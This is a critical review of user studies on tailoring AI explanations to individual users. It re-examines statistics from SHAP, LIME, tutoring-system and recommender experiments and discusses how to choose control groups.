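Participants first answered questionnaires about their familiarity with charts, cognitive skills and knowledge of AI. Each participant then saw two of the three charts, chosen at random and applied to different houses, and answered the same nine questions with both. Two questions asked which features mattered most, four asked about the direction of a feature's effect, and three asked how contributions add up. Collaris and colleagues expected more expert users to benefit from the more complex charts.

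The first study had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The following percentages are a typical participant's chances of answering correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression model.

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of the effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
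| How contributions add up | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Force plots did worse, mainly when they were the first chart a person saw. People who had already worked with another chart read force plots about as well as the other charts. The waterfall plot shows the addition explicitly, but it was no better than the bar chart among people who saw it first, and only slightly better among those who saw it second.

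In a second study with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues redrew the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom and moved the features that raise the price to the right side of the force plot. Overall scores hardly changed. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the change was not significant. They still advise against force plots and tentatively recommend bar charts.

With both studies combined, neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI changed which chart worked better. Cognitive skill had a few small effects, which did not support the original prediction. People with higher scores were somewhat better than others at adding up contributions on the plain bar chart, but worse than others on the waterfall plot. If the pattern is real, the more complex chart suits people with lower scores. But the researchers tested many combinations of skill, chart and question,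 and they describe the effects in the first study as inconsistent.

Most participants also made the same mistake. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% inferred an answer. SHAP values alone can't provide one, because they only show how much the feature's current value contributed to the prediction. A warning under the chart might help nearly everyone.

This is fairly strong evidence that the three measured traits are a poor basis for choosing among these charts, but the traits were self-reported, and graduates probably vary less in them than the general public does. Collaris and colleagues chose the size of the first sample to detect medium-sized differences between charts, so they could have missed small crossovers even with 546 people. The charts also all present the same numbers. People could differ more in how well they cope with different amounts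 of information, as in bike-rental models with one pair term and with three.

### Two studies in which everyone saw the same explanation

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people spend 20 minutes checking online comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, a bar chart showed the ten words that most influenced the label and their weights, as estimated by LIME, a method that fits a simple approximation to the model around a single case. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, scored out of 15.

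Only age and openness, a personality trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted these scores. Scores were about half a point lower for every ten years of age and for each step up the seven-point openness scale. Gender, experience with AI and the other four personality traits had no significant effect, and all the characteristics together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be much more similar than different, and they question whether to pursue explanations tailored to fine-grained characteristics.

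The experiment can't show whether tailoring helps, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. It tests whether traits predict how well people understand LIME's word weights. Even if they do, the same form could still be best for everyone, as with the lay users who read explanations less accurately than experts did. A trait can also look irrelevant when it matters a great deal. Suppose two equally large groups both score 2.8 with form A, but one scores 3.2 with form B and the other 2.4. A study that shows only form A would find no difference between the groups, yet giving each group its better form would raise the average from 2.8 to 3.0. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not compare types of explanation.

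In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check this result with better measures. By coincidence, they also had 149 participants. They replaced the ten-item personality questionnaire with a 44-item one and tested people's knowledge of machine learning instead of relying only on self-ratings. Participants guessed whether each of eight people from a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, then guessed again with the help of a model's prediction and a SHAP waterfall plot.

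The new design has the same limitation, since every participant saw waterfall plots. The unaided first round gives each person a baseline, so Khadar and colleagues could examine who changes most with help. But participants always saw the prediction and the plot together, in the second round, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from those of the prediction and practice. The model was also right about only four of the eight people, which limited how much anyone could benefit from its advice.

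The simple linear models again showed almost nothing. Khadar and colleagues then fitted GAMs, the same type of model that the bike-rental participants had to interpret, and found several interactions. For example, the change in people's trust in the AI depended on their combination of neuroticism and hours of machine-learning experience. These interactions are between two characteristics of the user, so they don't show that different forms of explanation suit different people. The outcomes were also trust and confidence, not understanding. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and with so many possible combinations, some would be significant by chance.

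Khadar and colleagues think the measurements are the main problem. A questionnaire taken once misses how people's reasoning changes from day to day and as they gain experience, so they propose recording how people actually use explanations, as recommender systems do. They also point out that studies of decision support mostly report null results, while the positive findings on user characteristics tend to come from settings where explanations show people why a system behaves as it does, as in one experiment with an intelligent tutoring system.

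### Evidence that the best form does differ

Two recent papers report that users' characteristics change which explanation works. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (Farmer and Ho, 2025), people guessed geographical locations with help from an AI. The study looked for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The effect of explanation type on complementarity depended on people's openness and experience. Farmer and Ho conclude that tailoring could help, but their abstract doesn't state whether the best type changed from one group to another, as a crossover requires. Openness also appeared in the two studies of 149 people, as a predictor of lower understanding in one and in combination with experience in the other. It is therefore a reasonable trait to name in advance in a new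 study, though nobody has yet replicated its effect.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report a crossover. They re-analysed parts of their own experiments on loan applications and job candidates, with 242 participants in all. In both experiments, participants saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each applicant, along with its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which shows how that applicant's features affected the recommendation. Others saw a model-centric explanation, which gives a rule or describes the model's general behaviour. A six-item questionnaire measured need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

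The crossover appeared when the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. People low in need for cognition copied the wrong recommendation 11% of the time with local explanations and 28% with model-centric ones. People high in need for cognition copied it 24% of the time with local explanations and 17% with model-centric ones. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage less analytical users from copying blindly, while more analytical users think harder about the explanation and persuade themselves to accept the mistake.

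The finding comes from only 133 decisions. The interaction is just significant (p = 0.041), but the effect is not significant within either group. The p-value is 0.10 for the group low in need for cognition, and the published coefficients imply roughly 0.2 for the other group. So local explanations may affect the two groups differently, but the data do not establish that they help one and harm the other. The paper also describes the measure of need for cognition inconsistently, as a split at the median, as a continuous score and as the two ends of the scale. With a p-value so close to 0.05, the choice of measure could decide whether the result is significant. The coefficients also imply copying rates of 62% to 81% in the hiring task, much higher than the percentages in the text, which may describe only the loan task.

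The original experiments found no difference between the groups. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications under one of six conditions, four of which included explanations. With explanations, people high in need for cognition were no more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and did not find the task easier (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction and confidence. These results are still compatible with a crossover, because they average over different kinds of explanation, so opposite effects would cancel. Only one of the eight loan cases combined a wrong AI recommendation with low AI confidence.

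Earlier research on need for cognition is also mixed. Cau and Spano describe a 2019 music-recommendation experiment by Millecamp and colleagues in which explanations made people low in the trait more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. In a 2020 follow-up, the same group found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived explanations. The results may differ because participants had to open the explanations themselves in the first experiment, while the explanations were always visible in the second.

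Even if the Cagliari crossover is real, a designer may not be able to use it. The system can switch explanations when the AI's confidence is low, but nobody knows then whether the AI is wrong. When the AI was unsure but right, local explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about nine percentage points, from 49% to just under 59%. Cau and Spano do not report this benefit separately for the two groups. If it is the same for both, showing analytical users the model-centric explanation whenever the AI is unsure would lower their share of correct decisions by about nine points when the AI is right and raise it by about seven when the AI is wrong. The switch would help only if the AI were wrong in more than half of its unsure cases. Otherwise local explanations would be the best single form for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing.

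## Checking what the tailoring was aimed at

Even when different explanations suit different users, a system can improve their insights only if it learns which explanation helps which user. It can't observe this directly, so it uses a signal, such as a rating or a test answer, and shows each user more of the explanations that score well on it. If the signal measures what users like, the system will learn to show explanations they like, which may not be the ones that help them.

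In the previous section's example of forms A and B, tailoring beat the best single form only if the system picked the right form for more than 60% of users. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the form that helps them more. A system that learns everyone's preference perfectly will then give 45% of users the wrong form, and the average insight score will fall from 2.76 to 2.74. More ratings or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the system already predicts preferences perfectly.

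### Signals a system can learn from

Ratings are the easiest signal to collect, because they take seconds and don't require a right answer. This suits them to open-ended tasks such as writing insights. In the bike-rental experiment, Rosenberger and colleagues asked people how helpful each model was for generating insights. Their first ratings came before they had written any, so they were predicting what would help them, with no feedback on whether they were right. *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta, 2023) used a similar signal for image classifiers. Users repeatedly rated the quality of explanations, and an algorithm looked for settings that did well on both the ratings and the classifier's accuracy.

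Task performance is closer to what the designer wants, but measuring it requires many questions with known answers. Suppose a user answers 70% of questions correctly with form A and 60% with form B. After ten questions with each form, a system that picks the form with the higher score will choose A only about two times in three. To choose A 90% of the time, it would need about 75 questions with each form.

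A designer can also start from what the user doesn't know yet. *I-CEE* (2023) describes a system for image classification that estimates which concepts a user already understands, then selects examples and explanations to teach the missing ones. The system is meant to help the user predict the model's decisions, which is much closer to understanding than a rating is. The researchers evaluated it in simulations and with 100 people. However, they simulated users' expertise rather than estimating it from a few answers by real users, which they left to future work.

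A system can use measured traits before it has shown the user any explanations. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a case study of tutoring software that gives students hints, reports that users' characteristics changed the effect of explanations. The researchers planned to tailor explanations to those characteristics and to investigate whether software could infer them from users' behaviour or eye movements. But a trait is useful only if the designer knows which form of explanation suits people who have it, and the studies in the previous section found few dependable links between traits and forms.

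The remaining option is to use past behaviour. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) measured how many pixels of an image people needed to see to identify the object, when different explanation methods determined which pixels appeared. The researchers then tried to build a recommender that would choose the best method for each person from that person's response pattern, but they found no distinct groups of users to base it on in their fairly small sample. The best method seemed to depend on the image.

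### Preference against performance in a simulated car

Silva and colleagues compared these targets directly in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city of seven by seven blocks, with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and gave a reason in one of three forms: a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree (a flowchart of true-or-false checks).

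About 30% of the time, the car suggested the opposite of the best direction. Its explanation then always included an irrelevant factor, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers had told participants to do the opposite of what the car suggested when they saw such a factor, so anyone who read the explanation properly could catch the mistake. The main measure was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

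#### Which form people liked and which one helped

In the first study, 30 people each completed three drives with each form of explanation. They preferred sentences to pictures and pictures to decision trees (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures (p = 0.002). Trees took the longest to read, but after making a mistake, people using trees were the least likely to make another straight away.

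The averages for preference and performance thus mostly pointed to the same form, but individual preferences were less informative. When Silva and colleagues grouped people by their favourite form, they found no sign that people who favoured pictures did best with pictures. The study had only 30 people, most of whom probably favoured sentences, so the other groups must have been very small.

Part of the advantage of sentences may have come from memory. There were only six different sentences, and some participants said they had memorised the correct ones. For the second study, the researchers increased the number to 47 and made the other two forms more complex. A pilot with 12 people showed no significant change in the pattern.

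#### How the balanced strategy worked

The second study had 60 participants and compared ways of choosing the form at each junction. The preference strategy used people's yes-or-no answers about whether they wanted to see that form again, and the performance strategy used their wrong turns. Both strategies showed a form less often the more "no" answers or wrong turns it had accumulated.

The balanced strategy mixed the two:

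chance of showing a form = λ × its chance under the preference strategy + (1 − λ) × its chance under the performance strategy

A neural network set the weight λ by predicting which way the person would turn. When it gave an 80% probability to a correct turn, λ was 0.8, which gave the preference strategy more weight than the performance strategy. When it gave an 80% probability to a wrong turn, λ was 0.2. Suppose the preference strategy would show this user a picture 60% of the time and the performance strategy only 10%. The user would then see a picture 50% of the time when λ was 0.8 and 20% of the time when it was 0.2.

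To do this, the system had to have information about the right direction. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to get in real use. The problem is greater for a system that gives advice, because if it had information showing that its suggestion was wrong, it could correct the suggestion instead of choosing a form of explanation that helps the user notice the error.

#### Results

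Each person completed three drives with the balanced strategy and three with one alternative, in varying order. The last three columns of the table give the published p-values.

| Balanced strategy compared with | People | Wrong advice accepted | Steps beyond the shortest route | Fit with preferences, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | 0.018 (balanced better) | 0.038 (balanced better) | 0.117 |
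| Random choice | 12 | 0.033 (balanced better) | 0.153 | 0.036 (balanced better) |
| Performance only | 24 | 0.146 | 0.314 | 0.959 |
| Sentences for everyone | 12 | 0.869 | 0.377 | 0.825 |

People accepted less wrong advice when the system took their performance into account than when it followed their preferences alone. This supports the idea that preference is a poor target, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The published test statistics match these p-values only if the tests were one-sided, which means they counted only differences in the predicted direction and so halved the p-values. With the usual two-sided tests, 0.018 becomes about 0.036, and the two results for random choice and the one for extra steps are no longer significant. The statistic for wrong advice also implies that only six people did better with the balanced strategy, while the other six did equally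 well with both.

The preference strategy may also have failed because it had too little information about users' preferences. It learned mainly from complaints, so a user who never answered "no" would see all three forms equally often, as with random choice. The experiment can't separate the effect of this lack of information from the harm of following preferences.

What people said they liked also depended on when they answered. During the drives, they approved of more explanations under the preference strategy than under the balanced one (p = 0.02). Afterwards, they tended to say that the balanced strategy had suited their preferences better, but the difference was not significant. The performance strategy, which ignored their preferences, also did well in these later judgements. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared most about reaching the goal. A designer who collects ratings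 during a task may therefore optimise something that users do not value much once the task is over.

The balanced strategy did not differ detectably from giving everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues infer that it will not do worse than the best single form in a new setting, which would spare designers a preliminary study. Twelve people are too few to support that inference, because the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The small difference in wrong advice also favoured sentences, as the one-sided p-value of 0.869 indicates. The researchers estimate that the whole study would have needed more than 240 participants.

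### Tailored descriptions of films and cameras

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), ran four experiments to test whether short product descriptions help people judge how much they will like a film or a camera. Participants rated a product from 1 to 7 after reading its description, then rated it again after trying it. A good description leaves only a small gap between the two ratings. In the first three experiments, reading Amazon reviews substituted for trying the product. In the fourth, participants watched short films.

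Some participants got descriptions covering features they had said mattered to them, such as a favourite actor or a camera's zoom. Others got descriptions whose features did not depend on their answers. A third group got descriptions that contained no features but gave other information, such as whether a film was in a top 100 list. The table leaves out the third group's scores but includes its members in the number of participants.

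| Experiment | People | Rating gap, untailored features | Rating gap, tailored features | Satisfaction, untailored | Satisfaction, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people liked tailored descriptions more but judged the products less accurately. The difference in accuracy was significant only for cameras, where tailoring significantly increased satisfaction and reduced accuracy compared with untailored features. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore overstate their results when they conclude that tailoring was "in most cases clearly detrimental" to people's decisions. When people watched the films, both differences were small and went the other way. Many of the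 tailored descriptions in that experiment named actors whom participants did not recognise, so the tailoring may have meant little to them.

The camera result also depends on how one treats people who gave no first rating. Participants could say they had no opinion, and they did so 16.7% of the time with untailored descriptions but only 1.6% of the time with tailored ones. The averages leave these cases out. If each counted as a gap of 3 points, the largest possible gap from the middle of the scale, the tailored group would still do worse, with an average gap of about 1.90 against 1.45 for the untailored group. If each counted as 6 points, the largest possible gap, both groups would average about 1.95. Tintarev and Masthoff reject both substitutions because the first may hide how little a description told people and the second exaggerates it. The safest conclusion is that tailoring made people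 more likely to form an opinion about a camera without making those opinions more accurate.

The measure somewhat favours vague descriptions. Someone who gives a first rating of 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while someone who gives a 7 because they saw a favourite actor's name can be wrong by 6.

The camera experiment suggests a plausible way for tailoring to fail. The untailored descriptions gave each camera's type, brand and price, which a panel of 11 people, some from a photography club, had rated the most important features. The tailored descriptions replaced these with the features each participant had named. A buyer may care most about zoom but learn more about a camera's overall quality from its price.

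### The same bandit method in image classification

The method used to choose models for the bike-rental users had done better in its first test, when Schröppel and Förster used it to tailor explanations of an image classifier. Their abstract does not report the number of participants or how they measured effectiveness.

How the result bears on the bike-rental experiment depends on the measure used. If people rated the explanations, the study shows that the algorithm can find explanations people like, which is consistent with the null result on insights. If people had to predict what the classifier would do, the study is evidence that this kind of tailoring can improve understanding, and the bike-rental result needs another explanation, such as a different task or an insensitive score. Anyone citing the study in support of tailoring should first check the full paper to see which measure it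 used.

### Did the bike-rental system learn real needs?

Rosenberger and colleagues conclude from the ratings that users had distinct needs, mainly because the algorithm gave 53 people 44 different models and the ratings had a positive information gain. Both results are close to what we would expect from random ratings.

#### The number of different models

Suppose the system had ignored the ratings and given each of the 53 people one of the 92 models at random. The chance that a particular model goes to nobody is (91/92)^53, or about 0.56. The expected number of different models in use is therefore:

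92 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40

The standard deviation is about 2.4, so a count of 44 or more would occur roughly one time in ten.

A higher count wouldn't have settled the matter either. If every user had a real need for one particular model, and these needs were spread evenly over all 92, the expected count would again be about 40. Only a low count could have been revealing, because it would have shown many users converging on the same few models. The count of 44 is evidence against a single favourite that the algorithm could easily detect, but it is consistent with both individual needs and noise.

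#### The information gain

Information gain runs from 0, when a user's ratings of an option such as three pair terms split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. A handful of random ratings already averages well above 0. With three, all agree a quarter of the time, for a gain of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, for a gain of 0.08. The average is:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.31

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of ratings and for a more generous user who approves of 70% of models regardless of what they look like.

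| Ratings of an option | Average gain, random user who approves of 50% | Average gain, random user who approves of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

When someone rates 12 models, each option gets about four ratings if the setting has three options, and about three if it has four. The right comparison for the observed gains is the figures in the table, not zero. The algorithm inflates the gain further because it tends to avoid an option after a bad rating, which leaves that option with only one or two ratings and a high gain.

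Rosenberger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a participant whose ratings were all positive or all negative for five of the 14 options. A user who rated at random would average 3.5 such options with three ratings per option, and seven with two ratings per option.

Nearly everyone disliked models in which only the wind-speed curve had to run in one direction. This is the best evidence that the ratings were more than noise, since random ratings would not produce such agreement. But because the dislike was so widely shared, it is a reason to remove those models for all users and doesn't support tailoring.

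#### Checks that would settle it

The simplest check is to show people some of the same models twice, well apart, and see whether they give the same rating. If each of the 53 people rated four models again, there would be 212 pairs of ratings. If users approved of half the models at random, about 50% of the pairs would match, and rarely more than 57%. Users who approve of most models repeat their ratings more often by chance, so the researcher should compare the share of matching pairs with how often the same person gives two different models the same rating.

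Stable ratings could still reflect tastes that everyone shares. To find out whether needs are individual, a researcher could set aside some of each user's ratings and predict them first from that user's other ratings, then from everyone else's average ratings. If the user's own ratings do not predict better, there is nothing individual for the system to learn, or too few ratings to learn it from. The researcher could also run the whole procedure twice with the same people. If the two runs were unrelated and every option were equally likely, the two final models would share about 1.2 of their four settings on average.

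Passing these checks would show that people have stable individual preferences, but not that satisfying them improves insight. The control group could provide evidence on this without a new experiment. Its 55 members also rated models before they received one at random. The researchers could use each person's ratings to rank all 92 models, find the rank of the model that person received, and check whether people with better-ranked models wrote better insights. Because the models were assigned at random, a clear link would suggest that the match itself helped. With 55 people, this analysis would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.37 or more, so it would probably miss a modest benefit.

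## Choosing what to compare a tailored explanation with

Rosenberger and colleagues gave the control group random models from the same set the algorithm used. They could instead have given that group no model, the model that works best on average, or a model the algorithm had chosen for somebody else. Each comparison tests something different, so a tailored system can outperform one control but not another.

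### Four possible controls

A control group that sees no explanation can show whether explaining the model helps, but not whether tailoring the explanation helps. If the tailored group does better, an ordinary explanation might have helped just as much, and sometimes even one with no useful content will. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had people practise chess puzzles with a program that recommended a move after each mistake. One group saw only the move. A second also read an explanation with no useful content, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

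During practice, people who read empty explanations scored significantly higher than people who read none (0.130 against 0.119, on a measure that rewards speed and few moves). In the test, their average fell to 0.102, below the 0.129 of the group with informative explanations (p = 0.024) and slightly below the 0.110 of the group with none. A researcher who looked only at practice scores, and compared the empty text only with no explanation, would have concluded that it was a good explanation. The test result is less secure, because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, taking over five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes.

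A random control shows whether tailoring beats a blind choice. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, argue that the blind choice should hand out each option as often as the tailored rule does. They study rules that use people's characteristics to decide who gets a treatment, and they define the benefit of a rule as follows, where p is the share of people who get the treatment under the rule:

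benefit = average outcome under the rule − [p × average outcome if everyone gets the treatment + (1 − p) × average outcome if nobody does]

Without this adjustment, a rule can look good simply because it gives a helpful treatment to more people.

Comparing a tailored explanation with the best single form shows whether tailoring is worth building, since a designer who has one form that works well for everyone doesn't need to tailor. The last option is to compare it with the form that the system chose for another user. If the researcher shuffles the chosen forms among the participants in the comparison group, each form appears equally often in the tailored and shuffled groups. A form that is better for everyone then helps both groups equally, and any remaining difference comes from the match between form and user.

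The table shows average scores in two invented situations. In the first, users need different forms, as in the earlier example of forms A and B, and the system always gives each user the right one. In the second, form A is better for everyone (3.0 points against 2.4), and the system has learned to give it to 90% of users.

| What people receive | Users need different forms | Form A is better for everyone |
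|---|---|---|
| Tailored form | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| A or B at random, with equal chances | 2.72 | 2.70 |
| Best single form | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| Another user's tailored form | 2.73 | 2.94 |

Tailoring outperforms the equal-chance control by about the same amount in both situations, although only the first involves any real matching. Its advantage over another user's form is 0.19 points in the first situation and zero in the second. Comparing tailoring with the best single form also reveals the lack of matching in the second situation, but only because we know that the best form is A. A researcher who wrongly chose B would find a 0.54-point advantage for tailoring in that situation.

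### Why another user's explanation is not enough

A system can match people to forms better than chance and still do worse than giving everyone the best single form. The earlier system that picked the right form for only 55% of users gave them an average of 2.74, which is slightly more than the 2.72 they would get with somebody else's form but less than they would get with the best single form.

A large experiment on political messages had a similar result. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for individual participants, using details such as age and political affiliation. Some people received a message tailored to their own attributes, some a message tailored to false ones, and some a single untailored message. The table gives the average change in opinion, in percentage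 points, compared with a control group.

| Message | NATO support | Average of four issues |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the person's own attributes | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Tailored to false attributes | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Best untailored message | 8.4 | 6.2 |

On NATO, correctly tailored messages persuaded people more than falsely tailored ones (p < 0.001), but the untailored message was more persuasive still (p = 0.042). Over all four issues, correct tailoring did not differ significantly from either alternative. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which covers two further experiments, also found no evidence that tailored messages persuade people more than a single generic one. Persuading people is different from helping them understand a model, so these results are weak evidence about how well tailored explanations work. But they do show that using only one of the two controls could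 have led to the wrong conclusion about tailoring on NATO.

The choice of donor, the person whose explanation someone else receives, also affects the result. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a language model that sorted news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Swapping in a random user's articles lowered the model's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but random users also write about different topics. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's articles and 0.9 points with an artificial history that matched the original in topics and wording.

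The reader in that study was a language model, but the same problem arises with human readers. An explanation tailored to a novice will probably suit an expert badly, and a system with just two versions, one for novices and one for experts, could avoid that mismatch. Comparing each reader's own explanation with one tailored to someone of similar expertise is a stricter test of whether finer tailoring adds anything.

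Romanova and colleagues also show how a poor baseline can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. Giving a model the user's own articles improved accuracy by 4.8 points over the same model with the articles hidden, but by only 2.3 points over a model trained to work without them. Likewise, a user study should compare tailored explanations with the best fixed explanation the designer can produce, because a tailored system with the tailoring switched off is too easy to beat.

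### The weak contrast in the bike-rental experiment

Because all 92 bike-rental models were reasonable ones, a random draw will often give people a model that suits them. This shrinks the difference between the groups:

expected difference = (share of the tailored group with a suitable model − share of the control group with one) × benefit of a suitable model

Suppose half of the models suit any given user, and the algorithm finds a suitable one for 70% of people. A model chosen at random would suit 50%, a difference of only 20 percentage points. If a suitable model improves a person's insights by half a standard deviation, the group averages will differ by just 0.1 standard deviations, and a researcher would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect this reliably. With 108 people in total, a suitable model would have to improve insights by about 2.7 standard deviations for the difference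 to be reliably detectable.

A random control can also make a positive result misleading. The algorithm would have learned to avoid the widely disliked models that restrict only the wind-speed curve, while some people in the control group would have received them by chance. If the tailored group had written better insights, seeing fewer of those models might have been the reason.

Giving the control group other users' models would solve the second problem but not the first, because another user's model may suit a person just as often as a random one. For a stronger contrast, a researcher needs forms that differ more, or donors whose ratings are opposite to the recipient's. If nobody in the control group had a suitable model, the expected difference in the example would rise from 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations, and about 130 people per group would be enough. Using opposite donors helps test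 whether the match can matter at all, but it exaggerates the match's practical value, since no sensible designer would give everyone the wrong form.

### A tutoring system with a very large effect

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports one of the largest effects in this field. The study used a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, where the solver must choose a value for each variable without breaking any rules. The system gives students hints, for example when they have neglected a useful tool. A button below each hint leads to as many as six pages explaining why the student received it and how the software calculated the student's score.

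*Toward Personalized XAI*, an earlier study of the same system, found that students low in conscientiousness learned more when they had these explanations, while highly conscientious students did not benefit. Students low in need for cognition paid the explanations less attention. Bahel and colleagues therefore designed a version for students low in both traits. Its first explanation page opens automatically beside the hint. If a student closes the explanations within 27 seconds, a box appears with a description of their value and a prompt to confirm leaving. That limit was the median time that students high in need for cognition spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

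The researchers selected 39 students who scored below the earlier study's medians on both traits. Twenty-three used the new version and 16 the original. The students read a textbook chapter, took a test, solved three problems with the tutoring system and then took a similar test. Three students with the new version never received a hint, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. The learning gain is the improvement from the first test to the second as a share of the largest possible difference.

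| | Explanation shown upfront | Original interface |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 16 |
| Saw the first explanation page | 20 | 7 |
| Went on to further pages | 14 | 3 |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 (SD 0.2) | 0.2 (SD 0.1) |

The box seems to have contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it. Students with the new version felt they understood better why they received hints (p = 0.04). They also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but these differences were not statistically significant.

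#### Can the effect be this large?

The difference in learning was 2.88 standard deviations (p < 0.001). With an effect that large, a random student from the upfront group would outscore a random student from the control group about 98% of the time. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations of any kind improved decisions by only about 0.09 standard deviations, although decision quality is a different outcome from learning.

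The small sample makes the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.9 to 3.8. But even 1.9 is a very large effect, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers removed one outlier from each group, which reduces the spread and inflates the standardised effect. If each removed student had scored like the average member of the other group, the effect would still be about 2.2 with both included.

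The control group's results are more puzzling. Seven of its members opened the explanations. If reading them caused the large gain, these students should have learned much more than the other nine. But the control group's gains had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the readers' average gain can have been at most about 0.2 above that of the non-readers, or 0.3 if the standard deviation was rounded down. This is well below the difference of 0.5 between the treatment and control groups. Perhaps the readers read too little, as only three went beyond the first page, or perhaps the removed outlier was a reader who had learned a lot.

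Across both groups, students who paid more attention to the explanations also learned more (a correlation of 0.5). But the upfront group was higher on both measures, so the correlation would appear even if attention made no difference within either group. The description of the procedure also doesn't mention random assignment, which matters a great deal with so few students. The effect may be real, but a designer should not expect an effect close to 2.88 until another team has repeated the study.

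#### The missing group

Even if the effect was measured exactly, it cannot show that the new version suits these students better than others, because every participant was low in both traits. Suppose highly conscientious students' gain also rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the page opens automatically. Then the designer should open it for everyone, without tailoring. If their gain falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the system should treat the two kinds of student differently. Distinguishing these cases requires a study that includes both kinds of student and tests for a crossover interaction.

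The students' comments make a general improvement plausible. Three of the nine who never opened the explanations said they had not noticed the button, which could happen to students with any personality.

Bahel and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which patients and clinicians both saw a simpler and a more detailed explanation of a system for managing a speech impairment. Each group preferred the version made for it. This is a crossover in preference, and adding a comprehension test to the same design would show whether there is also a crossover in understanding. Bahel and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Hostetter and colleagues in which tailored explanations improved learning. A tutoring system told students who cared about learning that its suggestions would help them learn, and told students who cared about efficiency that they would finish sooner. To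 attribute the improvement to the match between message and student, one would also need to know how much students learn when each group gets the other group's message.

### The same six sentences in a different order

The best comparison so far is in Munduku and Negre's *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026). They tested whether people understand an explanation better when its order follows what those people emphasised in their own writing. Every participant received the same six sentences about a recommended event, and only the order changed.

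First, 135 people began a writing phase, and 122 completed it. They read about four services, such as a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit delivery, and wrote freely about each. The information always covered six topics: price, access, what the offer includes, what the experience is like, availability, and conditions of use. The software then computed each person's order in five steps:

1. It splits each text into sentences and uses a language model to measure how similar in meaning each sentence is to each of the six pieces of information. A piece counts as mentioned if its highest similarity is at least 0.46.
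2. It turns the highest similarities of the mentioned pieces into shares. If someone mentions price, access and availability with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, their shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Pieces that the person doesn't mention get zero.
3. It rescales the shares so that each text has equal weight, then averages them over the person's four texts.
4. It sorts the topics from the highest average to the lowest.
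5. It finds the two topics that the person most often mentions in the same sentence and moves the later one directly behind the earlier one.

For example, if the sorted order starts with price and ends with access, but the person usually mentions the two together, access moves up to second place. The last step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so most of the final orders came directly from the ranking in step 4. Since every mentioned piece has a similarity of at least 0.46, this ranking mainly reflects how regularly a person brings up each topic.

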